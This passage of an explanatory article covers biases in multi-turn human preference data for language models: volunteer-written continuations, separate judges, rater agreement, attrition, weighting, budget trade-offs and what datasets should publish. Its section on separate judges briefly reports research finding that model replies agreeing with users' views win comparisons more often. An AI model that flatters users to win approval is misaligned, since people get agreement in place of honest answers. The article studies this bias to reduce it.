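The main new distortion is that different people can write the user's messages in one conversation. Ana wanted her heating fixed, but a volunteer who continues her conversation has to guess what she would say next. The instructions also encouraged volunteers to vary the conversation, including by changing its original aim. With only one follow-up per reply, nobody can tell whether a branch went badly because of the reply or because of the volunteer who continued it.

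Volunteers also wrote most of the assistant's replies. Reinforcement learning on the resulting rankings didn't improve models as consistently as it had for InstructGPT, and Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because the rankings didn't compare replies from their own model. A tree with model-written replies would avoid this problem.

### A separate judge

Having someone other than the user judge the replies is meant to reduce flattery. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) reports that replies are more likely to win comparisons if they match the user's views. A separate judge has less reason to enjoy that agreement, but also knows less about what the user wanted.

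Outsiders find it hard to guess which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators made this judgment for 175 pairs of dialogues, with the option of rating the two systems about the same. The two annotators in each pair agreed only 47.4% of the time (kappa = 0.19).

Discussion can bring raters into agreement. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022), groups of three outsiders rated conversations between users and people imitating a search assistant. At first, their agreement on whole conversations was slightly worse than chance (kappa of −0.13), although most ratings differed by at most one grade. After two rounds of revision and a discussion, kappa was 0.96. But the user took no part in the discussion and may still disagree with the ratings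 the outsiders settled on.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) suggests that it matters more for a rater to know the user's purpose than to agree with other raters. Its simulated users each had a full description of a need and rated how well an agent had met it. Two human annotators agreed more closely with an outside AI judge than with these simulated users, but the simulated users' ratings better separated successful results from failures.

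People's experience of working with a model can also differ from how good its output looks. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) collected 1,015 interactions with four models from the GPT-3 era. The model that did worst in tests without interaction sometimes matched or outperformed the others when people worked with it.

A live conversation can't wait for a separate judge to choose between candidate replies, so the collection system can pick at random which one enters the history. The person writing the messages doesn't judge any replies, and other people compare the recorded candidates later. If the writer notes beforehand what they want from the conversation, those judges will have to guess less about it.

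### Correcting data that already exist

For data already collected, the analyst can choose only what to compare and how to count it.

| Practice | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rank models on opening turns only | Lock-in and attrition | No evidence about later turns |
| Report results by turn | Averages that hide a change | Several possible causes of the change |
| Cluster errors by person and conversation | Error bars that are too narrow | Bias in the estimate itself |
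| Weight conversations equally | Long conversations dominating the result | Missing late turns |
| Model the probability of stopping | Attrition that depends on recorded facts | Attrition for unrecorded reasons |

Results by turn are much more informative if the analyst also follows the same group of people across turns. In the earlier attrition example, the 288 people who reached the fourth turn had a mean of 75.6 at every turn, so the overall mean rose entirely because other people left. If the mean of these 288 had also changed, the analyst would know that the conversation or people's standards had changed.

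Clustering by person also covers correlation within a conversation, as long as each conversation has only one judge. If several people judge the same conversation, the analyst should cluster by both person and conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) similarly clusters its 10,022 conversations by participant and by the considerations the AI raised, since the same consideration can come up with many people.

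Weighting conversations equally changes what the win rate measures. Suppose A wins 50% of the votes in 900 conversations with one vote each, and 70% in 100 conversations with nine votes each. Pooling the votes gives A 60%, while weighting conversations equally gives 52%. The first figure is an average over votes and the second is an average over conversations, so an analyst should state which one they want before seeing the result.

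None of these practices can recover histories that the collection never generated. Weighting makes rare conversations count for more, but if the conversation always continues from the chosen reply, the probability of continuing from the rejected reply is zero, and the weight, which is one divided by that probability, is undefined. Modelling the probability of stopping has the same limit, because it can't create fourth turns for a group in which nobody reached one.

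### Filling in missing turns

A language model could simulate the late turns of people who left, but their reasons for leaving are usually not recorded. Basing the simulator on people who stayed means assuming that those who left would have behaved similarly, the same untestable assumption that weighting requires. Adding thousands of simulated turns also narrows the error bars without adding any information about the missing people.

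In PRISM-X, simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models but not individual preferences, and they were much more alike than real users. They are therefore reasonable for testing an interface or producing rare conversation histories that people then judge. Using them to estimate averages is defensible if the simulator has accurately predicted real late turns that were withheld from it, and if the results clearly label simulated turns. However, that test covers only users who stayed in the conversation long enough to produce late turns.

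A better remedy is to pay a random sample of those who left to continue. In the attrition example, 400 of 1,000 people left after the first turn. Suppose 40 of them return and give a mean rating of 50. The 600 who stayed gave a mean of 66.7, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 0.6 × 66.7 + 0.4 × 50 = 60, which is correct. The small sample adds an error of about 1 point, but the method works only if nearly everyone in the sample agrees to return.

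### What 12,000 judgements can buy

Suppose a developer can afford 12,000 judgements and wants to compare models A and B. The first option is 12,000 single-turn comparisons, each by a different person. The second is 3,000 four-turn conversations that use only the preferred model after the first turn. The third is also 3,000 four-turn conversations, but both models reply at every turn, and the conversation continues from the chosen reply 80% of the time. The table gives 95% margins of error for A's win rate, in percentage points, assuming that nobody leaves early.

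| Design | Opening turn | Turn 2 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | ±0.9 | – | – |
| Locked-in | ±1.8 | – | – |
| Partly randomised | ±1.8 | ±2.2 | ±3.5 |

The figures for later turns are weighted to approximate choosing every continuation by coin toss. Only the partly randomised design can also be used to test whether the previous reply affects the next choice. With turns 2 to 4 pooled, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 points. Correlation between one person's answers reduces this power only slightly, because each turn has its own random continuation.

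The locked-in conversations also produce 9,000 comparisons between two replies from the same model. These can't rank A against B, but they can help train a reward model. If the errors in these comparisons have a correlation of 0.2 within a conversation, the comparisons provide about as much information as 6,400 independent ones. Randomly assigning 20% of people a model to continue with would also allow a fair comparison of the models' later ratings without more judgements.

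Attrition makes data from late turns more expensive. If 30% of people leave after each turn, the budget covers about 4,700 conversations, but only 1,600 reach the fourth turn. This attrition widens the margin of error at that turn from ±3.5 to ±4.7. The result also describes only the people who stayed.

Single-turn comparisons are clearly best for a developer who cares only about first replies. A developer who doesn't yet know whether conversation history affects preferences might split the budget between 6,000 single-turn comparisons and 1,500 partly randomised conversations. Together, these would measure the opening preference to within 1.1 points and probably detect an effect of the previous reply if it was at least 5 points.

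### What a dataset should publish

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. To let others judge the bias, a multi-turn dataset should include:

- The continuation rule, including what happens after a tie, and the probability with which each reply could have entered the history.
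- Every candidate reply, including rejected ones, with the model version, sampling settings and position on the screen.
- An anonymous identifier for each person and conversation, and the number of each turn.
- The strength of each preference, and any turn that the person skipped or that had no judgement.
- The reason each conversation ended, if known, along with any minimum or maximum length.
- The instructions and pay, and whether the judge had written the messages.
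- The comparisons that the developers removed, or at least how many they removed at each turn and why.

OpenAssistant's developers published their collection settings and released the completed trees, the unfinished trees, and the messages filtered out as spam. But the settings changed during collection, and the published list gives only the current values. A project that changes its continuation rule should record the rule with each turn, because otherwise nobody can calculate the right weights.

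Publishing this much detail makes people easier to identify, especially when someone's conversations are linked. Most of the analyses above need only a random identifier and the order of the turns, so a project can leave out exact times and personal details.
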